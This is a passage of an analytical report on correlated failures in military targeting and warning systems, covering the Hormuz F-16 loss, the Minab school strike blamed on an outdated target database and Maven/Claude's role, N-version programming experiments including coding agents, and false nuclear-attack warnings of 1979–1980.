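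On 6 December Central Command published a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at merchant ships and US forces. The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz* notes that the command did not say whether anything struck the F-16 or what kind of aircraft had targeted it. The command's full investigation continues.

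A Pentagon spokesman announced on the same day that the department would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to IANS's *US F-16 pilot ejected after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026). The phrase therefore probably isn't a hint that no missile hit the jet.

Two news reports based on anonymous sources suggest friendly fire. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which the leading theory was that a second F-16 shot down the first. The second pilot may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile without realising that the lock was on the other jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine had also reported that people familiar with the initial review suspected another American fighter had shot down the F-16. The two news reports may rely on the same review or even the same officials.

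If that theory is right, the F-16 pilot would have correctly believed a cruise missile was there but mistaken which object the radar was following, whereas Gettysburg's crew misidentified the object they meant to hit. A correct friendly symbol on a shared display might not have prevented the pilot's mistake unless the display also showed that the symbol and the locked target were the same aircraft.

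Friendly fire accounts for a large share of the fighter losses in this war. Three of the four F-15 losses that Slayton describes were the friendly-fire losses over Kuwait, and the fourth jet went down over Iran in April. As with Patriot in 2003, this share is a poor measure of the risk on any one flight.

The table sets out what is publicly known about the three cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Shared cause | Independent evidence available | Did it reach the shooter? | Known role of AI |
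|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, December 2024 | IFF software fault also present on other ships; a common belief aboard that IFF and Link 16 worked | Friendly symbols on a display outside the cruiser; voice calls | Not in time to stop either launch | None reported; officials describe faults in Aegis code |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Not established; one pilot reportedly fired on all three jets, possibly after warnings of Iranian aircraft | Apparently the pilot's own view of the jets; IFF evidence not public | Not known | None reported |
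| Hormuz, December 2026 | Not established; reportedly a lock on the wrong object | Not public | Not known | None reported |

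## One outdated target record: the Minab school strike

A building doesn't move or answer a radio challenge, so armed forces usually classify it long before anyone fires at it. They record the classification in a database, where an error can remain for years. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. A US intelligence database still listed the school as part of the naval base next door, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years.

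The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is publicly known comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American news organisations.

### How a building becomes a target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs MIDB, the database from which US forces develop targets. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. MARS, its automated replacement, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

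An analyst who identifies a site records its location and function. Officers planning a campaign can then search these records for a type of target, such as Iranian naval facilities. They work out exact coordinates for each site they choose, select a weapon and set a time. A ship's crew then loads the coordinates into a missile. These steps produce no new evidence of what the building is unless somebody looks at it again. A target file can therefore contain a position accurate to a few metres and a description of the building's function that is ten years old.

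The New York Times (2026) reported that when DIA data are old, intelligence officers should update them with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and that officers at Central Command must check what they receive. Staff sometimes skip these steps in the first days of a war.

The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it used AI for targeting. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The CIA confused two buildings, whereas the DIA's record for Minab had the right building but listed its former use. In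 both cases, people later in the process relied on a check that nobody had done properly.

### The correction that did not arrive

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

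In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the target database, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that the military ignored intelligence warnings before the strike and that analysts could not update all of the information in time. One of CNN's sources said, "It was obviously old info." The 2019 note about this particular building would have been much more useful to a planner than a general warning that many records are old.

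US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

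### Why several reviews missed the change

Several reviews of one record are independent checks only if the reviewers look at something other than the record. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings in a database change use each year. If nobody has inspected a building for ten years, the chance that its label is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If a reviewer rereads the record, finds nothing inconsistent and marks it as reviewed, the chance is still 9.6 percent. But a planner who mistakes last month's review date for an inspection date would put the chance at about 0.08 percent, more than a hundred times too low.

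Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If that is right, and the 2018 image described by Bloomberg is typical, the imagery on file already showed a school. Either nobody examined it closely, or the reviewers saw what the label had led them to expect.

Independent evidence was easy to find. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images covering 25 years. The school also had a website, and archived copies place the school beside the Revolutionary Guard compound (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). A reviewer who searched the web for schools near the base might have found the mistake without classified data.

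Analysts had little time to check the targets before the assault, however. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Erfan writes that the order for an assault of that size came in the last days of February. If a proper check takes an analyst two hours, 1,000 sites need 2,000 hours, which is four ten-hour days for a team of fifty. But the school had been separate from the base since about 2016, so analysts had years to correct the record in peacetime. According to the New York Times, one reason they didn't is that the DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than it gave Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

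Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and that Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. An intelligence reviewer tends to ask whether a building is still a valid target, while a civilian-harm specialist asks who is inside, and trying to find out might have led someone to a recent image.

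### The death toll and the unpublished report

Published counts of the dead range from 150 to about 180. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave one of the early figures, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a higher one in May. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the most detailed count, which comes from the Minab prosecutor.

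| Count | Reported by | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March | Ali and Stewart | 150 students | 150 |
| NPR, March | Michigan Public | at least 165 | many |
| Iranian officials, March | The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Bloomberg, May | Bloomberg Government | about 180 | not given |
| Bloomberg, September | Erfan | more than 150 | at least 123 |
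| Minab prosecutor, final count | Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils |

The prosecutor's count of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports describe a girls' school. The count comes from one side in the war, but it is lower than most earlier figures, including those in the American press, and is the only one with a full breakdown.

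The Pentagon's report appears to have been nearly complete for months. Lawmakers said that a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April and that the command had held it since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

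The Pentagon had still not released its report when the elections ended. O'Connor (2026) wrote on 26 November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the findings were unpublished, and they are not known to have been published since. CNN also reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike, so there may be no second official analysis to compare with the Pentagon's report.

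In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

### What Maven and Claude are known to have done

US forces certainly used Maven in the opening strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that in Iran Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a "common operating picture". It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated possible attack plans.

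Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both may describe the same work, if officers turned Claude's suggestions into targets. No public evidence shows that Claude suggested the school, although US forces also hit about 1,000 targets that day. Planners could instead have taken the site straight from an existing list of Iranian naval facilities.

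The wrong label long predated either system's use in the war, so neither system created it. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But by September, officials involved in the investigation had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record.

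These accounts are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and AI may have left less time for anyone to notice it. The staff's reported expectation resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of a warning, much as the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg trusted the absence of an IFF reply. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven did not do this adequately before.

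It remains unknown whether Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it above other targets, or wrote any description of it that an officer read. Congress may not know either. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI played in selecting targets, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes.

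### Too few links or too much reliance on one record

One interpretation of the Minab strike is that poor connections between systems caused the disaster. Someone in the US government had the correct information about the site almost seven years earlier, and a link between two systems could have given it to the planners. On this reading, the case resembles that of the Patriot battery that had almost no contact with other units when it shot down the Tornado.

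The other reading is that the military relied too much on one record. Everyone who used the official database got the same label, and each office that passed the target along made the label look better supported. If Central Command had kept its own list, based on its own imagery, that list might have conflicted with the database and prompted somebody to ask why.

Both readings fit the facts, because the label could spread from the database to its users but the analyst's correction could not reach the database. The first is better supported, since the correction existed and reporters have identified the missing link. The second helps explain why the repeated reviews failed, but a separate list would have helped only if analysts had compiled it from separate evidence, because a list copied from MIDB would have contained the same mistake.

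Keeping two independent lists of thousands of sites current would also take people the military doesn't have, so both lists might be out of date. Shanahan described targeting as a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill its posts.

Even if the software had linked the 2019 note to the official label, the planner would still have needed to see that the two conflicted and how old each one was. A hurried planner could have missed a note filed behind the label. If the software had let any analyst's note replace the label automatically, one mistaken note could have mislabeled a base as a school, or a school as a base, on every screen.

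Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that type of error. Longer target lists also contain more errors. If 0.5 percent of labels are wrong, a list of 100 sites contains 0.5 wrong labels on average, while a list of 1,000 contains five.

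### Maven's earlier record in combat

Maven's image-recognition models had been in use for more than eight years by then. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and the survivor lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was correct, but it couldn't show who was in the vehicle or whether they were a threat.

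The military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes after bombing targets in Iraq in February 2024. A Central Command official said computer vision had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, says the strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty. These accounts don't show whether Maven contributed to the harm.

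Airwars and The Intercept attempted a broader comparison in November 2026. They compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven's models arrived there, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
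| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 to 20 percent, but with so few strikes this could be due to chance, since the standard error of the increase is about 5 percentage points even if the strikes are independent.

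Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, more junior commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Maven may have contributed to the higher number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but so might each of these changes.

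The first Maven models were also unreliable in unfamiliar terrain. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, reports that their detection accuracy there was below 30 percent and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon. The article concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the same data don't show that AI increased the harm. Testing either claim would require a record of which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

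## When different designs prevent shared failure

The reviewers who reread the Minab record had no new evidence, and language models from different companies often made the same mistakes. A useful check has to fail on different cases from the system it checks. Engineers call this diversity, and they have tried to build it into software since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters of the method hoped that teams working in isolation would make unrelated mistakes.

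### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program received up to 100 simulated radar echoes and had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program first had to pass 200 tests, with a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

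Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives for independent failures. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Each of the common faults that the researchers first analysed affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them.

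Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task used. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make.

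Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A later UCLA study had found just one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance, but it reported no failure rates and so could not show whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics then tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently.

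Another objection, more relevant to weapons, is that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if several programs fail in the same way. If they fail differently, their disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can do something safe when its programs disagree. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed, because the aircraft could land without it. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. An air-defence crew that holds fire when its programs disagree will spare a friendly aircraft, but may not survive if the target is a missile.

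With voting, groups of three programs failed on 0.004 percent of cases on average, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 percent.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent work does not produce independent failures. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is a measure of how difficult x is. Two teams that work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance:

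chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what the result would be if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose two programs each fail half the time on the same 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest. Each program's failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together at a rate of 0.01² = 0.0001. The actual rate is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times as high. When one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other program has a 50 percent chance of failing too.

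Voting doesn't help in this example, because a majority of three also fails half the time on the difficult inputs. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, voting makes failure more likely, with a majority of three failing 65 percent of the time and a majority of five 68 percent. Voting is much more useful when no input causes more than a small minority of programs to fail. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable, at most 10 percent of programs failed on any input, and a majority of five failed about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of five would have failed more than 100,000 times less often than one program.

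In air defence, the Tornado that descended without an IFF reply in 2003 may have been an input that most systems would get wrong.

### Making the methods different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods. What is difficult for one method may then be easy for the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B:

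chance that both fail = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs written by two different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose programs written by method A fail half the time on 2 percent of inputs, and programs written by method B fail half the time on a different 2 percent. Then one program of each kind would never fail on the same input. If the methods instead share a quarter of their difficult inputs, the two programs fail together at a rate of 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125. That is 12.5 times the independent rate, but a quarter of the 0.005 rate for two programs written by the same method.

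Such gains are hard to plan. Developers can't measure θ for a new system, because that would take many separately written versions (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). When Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from data, it was positive for the 27 student programs and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. A second method may also be less reliable than the first, in which case two programs written by the better method could outperform a mixed pair.

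A majority vote among systems that use different methods can be wrong more often than any one of them alone. Suppose there are three kinds of difficult case, each making up 1 percent of all cases. System A always gets the first and second kinds wrong, B the first and third, and C the second and third. Each system alone is wrong 2 percent of the time, but two of the three are wrong on every difficult case, so the majority is wrong 3 percent of the time.

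### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the missile-defence specification of the 1980s. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million test cases, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

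Using different agent systems did not guarantee different mistakes. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to determine whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, thin triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

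Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, though Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong support for N-version programming. That program's 10,469 failures account for 218 of the 387. The other 47 programs contributed the remaining 169, and voting removed much less of that. A longer acceptance test would have been a cheaper remedy for the poor program. It failed about 1 percent of the time, so it had a 12 percent chance of passing 200 tests but would almost certainly have failed at least one of 1,000.

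In Kohli's test of nine language models, voting gained almost nothing over the best single model. Neither test involved radar tracks or drone video, so the results don't show how much a mixture of recognition models would gain. They do show that a group with one poor member can have a large average gain but almost no gain over its best member.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Sensors can differ more fundamentally than programs because they can respond to different physical effects. The US missile-warning system relied on this difference in 1979 and 1980, when false reports of a Soviet attack reached its command posts. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, had a centre in Colorado that processed satellite and radar data. The centre sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's main and alternate command posts.

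On 9 November 1979 simulated data entered NORAD's live computer and produced signs of a mass attack, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD officials recognised and corrected the error in only three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Even so, the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was woken and told of a Soviet missile attack. He was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

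The failure of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what followed in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. According to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, the count quickly jumped to 200 and SAC ordered its crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display also showed an attack.

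Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Satellites and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each post as well as through NORAD, and the displays of this direct data showed no launches. The numbers also didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed between the posts. NORAD recreated the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

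The random numbers made the 1980 error easier to catch. In a similar incident on 28 May, SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the alternate Pentagon post showed 9,000. Simulated data like those of 1979 are more dangerous because they are designed to resemble an attack, and they enter the system before it sends data to the command posts. Every post could then display the same believable picture, and officers who compared displays would find no conflict. A direct feed from a sensor could still expose the error, unless the simulation had entered that feed too.

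GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Hart and Goldwater, who dealt mainly with the June incidents, denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Their denial is more convincing for June than for 1979, because starting engines is reversible and officers quickly rejected the data. The call to Brzezinski makes the 1979 incident harder to play down.

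### Two kinds of sensor and their limits

Under the warning system's two-sensor rule, satellites first detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then searched for the missile itself. Sunlight or a fire might resemble a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but a radar wouldn't find a missile there. A piece of an old rocket falling from orbit could mislead a radar, as one did in October 1979, but satellites would not have detected a launch. The two sensors therefore tend to make errors in different cases, which is when Littlewood and Miller's covariance is lowest.

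Confirmation takes time, however. A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the radars could detect it several minutes after the satellites did. A submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner and destroy radars or command posts before they could confirm the attack or respond to it. A lack of reports from a radar could then mean either that no missile was coming or that the radar had been destroyed, which made it as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply.

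Two sensors can also both detect a real launch without showing whether it is an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the early path of one appeared to lead towards the United States. More sensors could confirm the launch, but officers had to wait to see where the missile went.

The rule also does not protect anything downstream of the sensors. Both incidents began in computers that handled results from many sources. NORAD afterwards built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to others. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers then had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. These changes dealt with known faults, but GAO told Congress in its 1985 report *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment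 System* that false reports had continued.

A sensitive system also requires a lot of checking. In the first half of 1980, officers held 2,159 routine conferences about unusual signals or changes to sensors, roughly twelve a day, and another 69 about possible threats. The first level of conference involved duty officers, the next brought in senior commanders, and the last, which the United States had never held, would have included the president. This arrangement let people take small, reversible precautions on weak evidence while they looked for stronger evidence.

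### Reactors, railways and airliners

Designers of other safety systems have made different choices about diversity, largely because false alarms have more serious consequences in some systems than in others. The descriptions of these practices below come from Knight and Leveson and from Littlewood and colleagues, not from current regulations.

| System | Form of diversity | Response to disagreement |
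|---|---|---|
| Two-channel reactor protection | Separate sensors, computers and actuators | Either channel can shut the reactor down |
| Airbus A310 slats and flaps | Two programs on different processors | The system disconnects after a set delay |
| Swedish railway signals | Two programs | The signals turn red |
| US missile warning, 1980 | Infrared satellites and radars | Officers confer and look for more data |

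Reactor engineers often use functional diversity, in which the channels measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. If either channel can order a shutdown, both have to fail for the reactor to keep running in a dangerous condition. This rule causes more unnecessary shutdowns, which cost money but are generally safe. Air defence can't use the same rule for firing, because launching a missile whenever any one system reports an enemy would make mistaken attacks more common. It could use the rule for holding fire, so that one credible friendly identification is enough to stop a launch.

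Airbus used different programs within the flight controls of each A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777, although it did use different processors. Keeping the software teams apart would have limited their conversations with the engineers who wrote the requirements, and Boeing considered those conversations an important way to find mistakes in the requirements. Both choices are defensible. Separate teams may avoid copying each other's coding errors, but their programs will still produce the same wrong answer if they all follow a wrong requirement.

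Regulators were cautious too. The 1992 civil aviation guidelines did not require diverse software. A company could offer it as an alternative to some standard checks, but had to show the benefit. Approval of the Airbus aircraft did not depend on diverse software.

Such gains are particularly hard to prove when failures must be extremely rare. The main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, although the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. Showing that the system meets the stricter target with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. The usual target for a catastrophic failure of flight controls was one in a billion hours. Showing this with the same confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility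 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at such low rates.

### What could differ in an AI-fused picture

An operational picture could be diverse at several points between the sensor and the screen, and each kind of diversity protects against different errors.

Using sensors that rely on different physics is the most promising form of design diversity, because some cases that are difficult for one sensor are easy for another. Fog that hides a vehicle from a camera has little effect on many radars. A painted decoy without a warm engine may deceive a camera but look wrong to an infrared sensor. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that functional diversity doesn't guarantee that design faults in the processing will be independent. If a radar and a camera both send their results through the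 same track-matching program, a fault in that program can attach both results to the wrong aircraft.

Different training data could help when one model's images lack a type of vehicle or contain wrong labels. The gain depends on whether the second data set covers the first one's gaps. Two companies might each collect thousands of images of tanks but none of a rare launcher. Armed forces could look for such gaps by comparing the data sets before they buy a second model.

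Using different base models is a less dependable way to prevent shared failure, because Bommasani and colleagues found mixed effects. Using different suppliers is even less dependable, as the coding experiment confirmed. A contract with two suppliers may still be worthwhile for another reason, as a backup if one withdraws its product or needs time to repair a fault.

The missile-warning incidents also suggest keeping one sensor's data out of the fused picture and using it only as a check. This reduces accuracy only slightly. If five radars each measure a position with an independent error of 100 metres, averaging all five gives an error of about 45 metres, and averaging four gives 50. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the difference is less than 3 metres. In return, staff can check the picture against a measurement that wasn't used to produce it.

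This separate channel has to stay separate until it reaches the person who uses it. A fifth radar that shares the others' faulty coordinate conversion would repeat their error. It also wouldn't help detect a wrong identity unless it carried evidence about identity, such as its own IFF replies. If its operator watches the fused picture all day, that picture may shape what the operator reports. SAC's direct displays worked in 1980 because they bypassed the faulty equipment and officers looked at and believed them.

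### What diversity costs

A second system forces a decision about what to do when the two disagree. Suppose each of two recognition models wrongly marks 1 percent of friendly vehicles as hostile and misses 5 percent of hostile ones. The results depend on both the rule and the correlation r between the models' errors:

| Rule for marking a vehicle hostile | Friendly vehicles marked hostile | Hostile vehicles missed |
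|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Both must agree, r = 0.5 | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Either is enough, r = 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

If the two models' errors are independent, requiring both to agree prevents 99 percent of mistaken hostile labels but nearly doubles the number of missed enemies. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring agreement prevents only half of the mistaken labels and still increases missed enemies by about half. An army that buys a second model without measuring how often both are wrong together can't tell which of these results it will get.

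A third system could break ties, but it needs to fail on different cases from the other two, or it will agree with whichever one shares its weakness. A person could decide instead by looking at the original image or calling a unit that can see the target, but that may take too long. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute, so a second opinion that took ninety seconds would have come too late. The same delay would hardly matter if the target were a building that had stood in the same place for years.

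Comparing the outputs of different systems can also reduce the diversity that the comparison depends on. Programs in the UCLA study had to produce certain intermediate results in a fixed order so that the system could compare them. Knight and Leveson argued that this requirement, along with a specification that prescribed the algorithms, left the programs with mostly superficial differences. Similarly, two military fusion systems that must report in one format, with the same list of identities and the same track numbers, are easier to compare but have less freedom to represent doubt in different ways. A system that corrects the odd one out by copying the majority's data into it reduces diversity further and can erase the only correct track.

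Extra equipment and procedures introduce failures of their own. Both systems depend on the single program that compares their answers, so a fault in it could block a correct warning or report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Procedures can also continue after the reason for them has gone. During the June 1980 alarm, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the confirmation did not stop the steps already under way.

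The last cost is money and skilled labour. Each extra version of a program means more coding and another set of people to test and maintain it. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment, run to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70 percent of the first one's failures, but they point out that spending the same money on one version might also have improved it. AI agents have since made extra versions of code much cheaper, but not extra recognition models, whose main expense may be labelled images of foreign equipment. If an army has only 1,000 images of a launcher and gives 500 to each of two models, the models may share fewer errors but both be worse at recognising it. Adding a radar or infrared sensor would avoid splitting the images, but the army would have to buy it, maintain it and get it to the right place.

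## Which tests and rules could limit shared failure

An army that adds a second sensor or model needs to test whether it fails on different cases from the first, but few rules require such a test. Most rules in force or under negotiation in December 2026 apply to a weapon or to an AI model. An operational picture is neither a weapon nor an AI model, although what it shows can determine which weapons fire.

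### Rules written for single weapons

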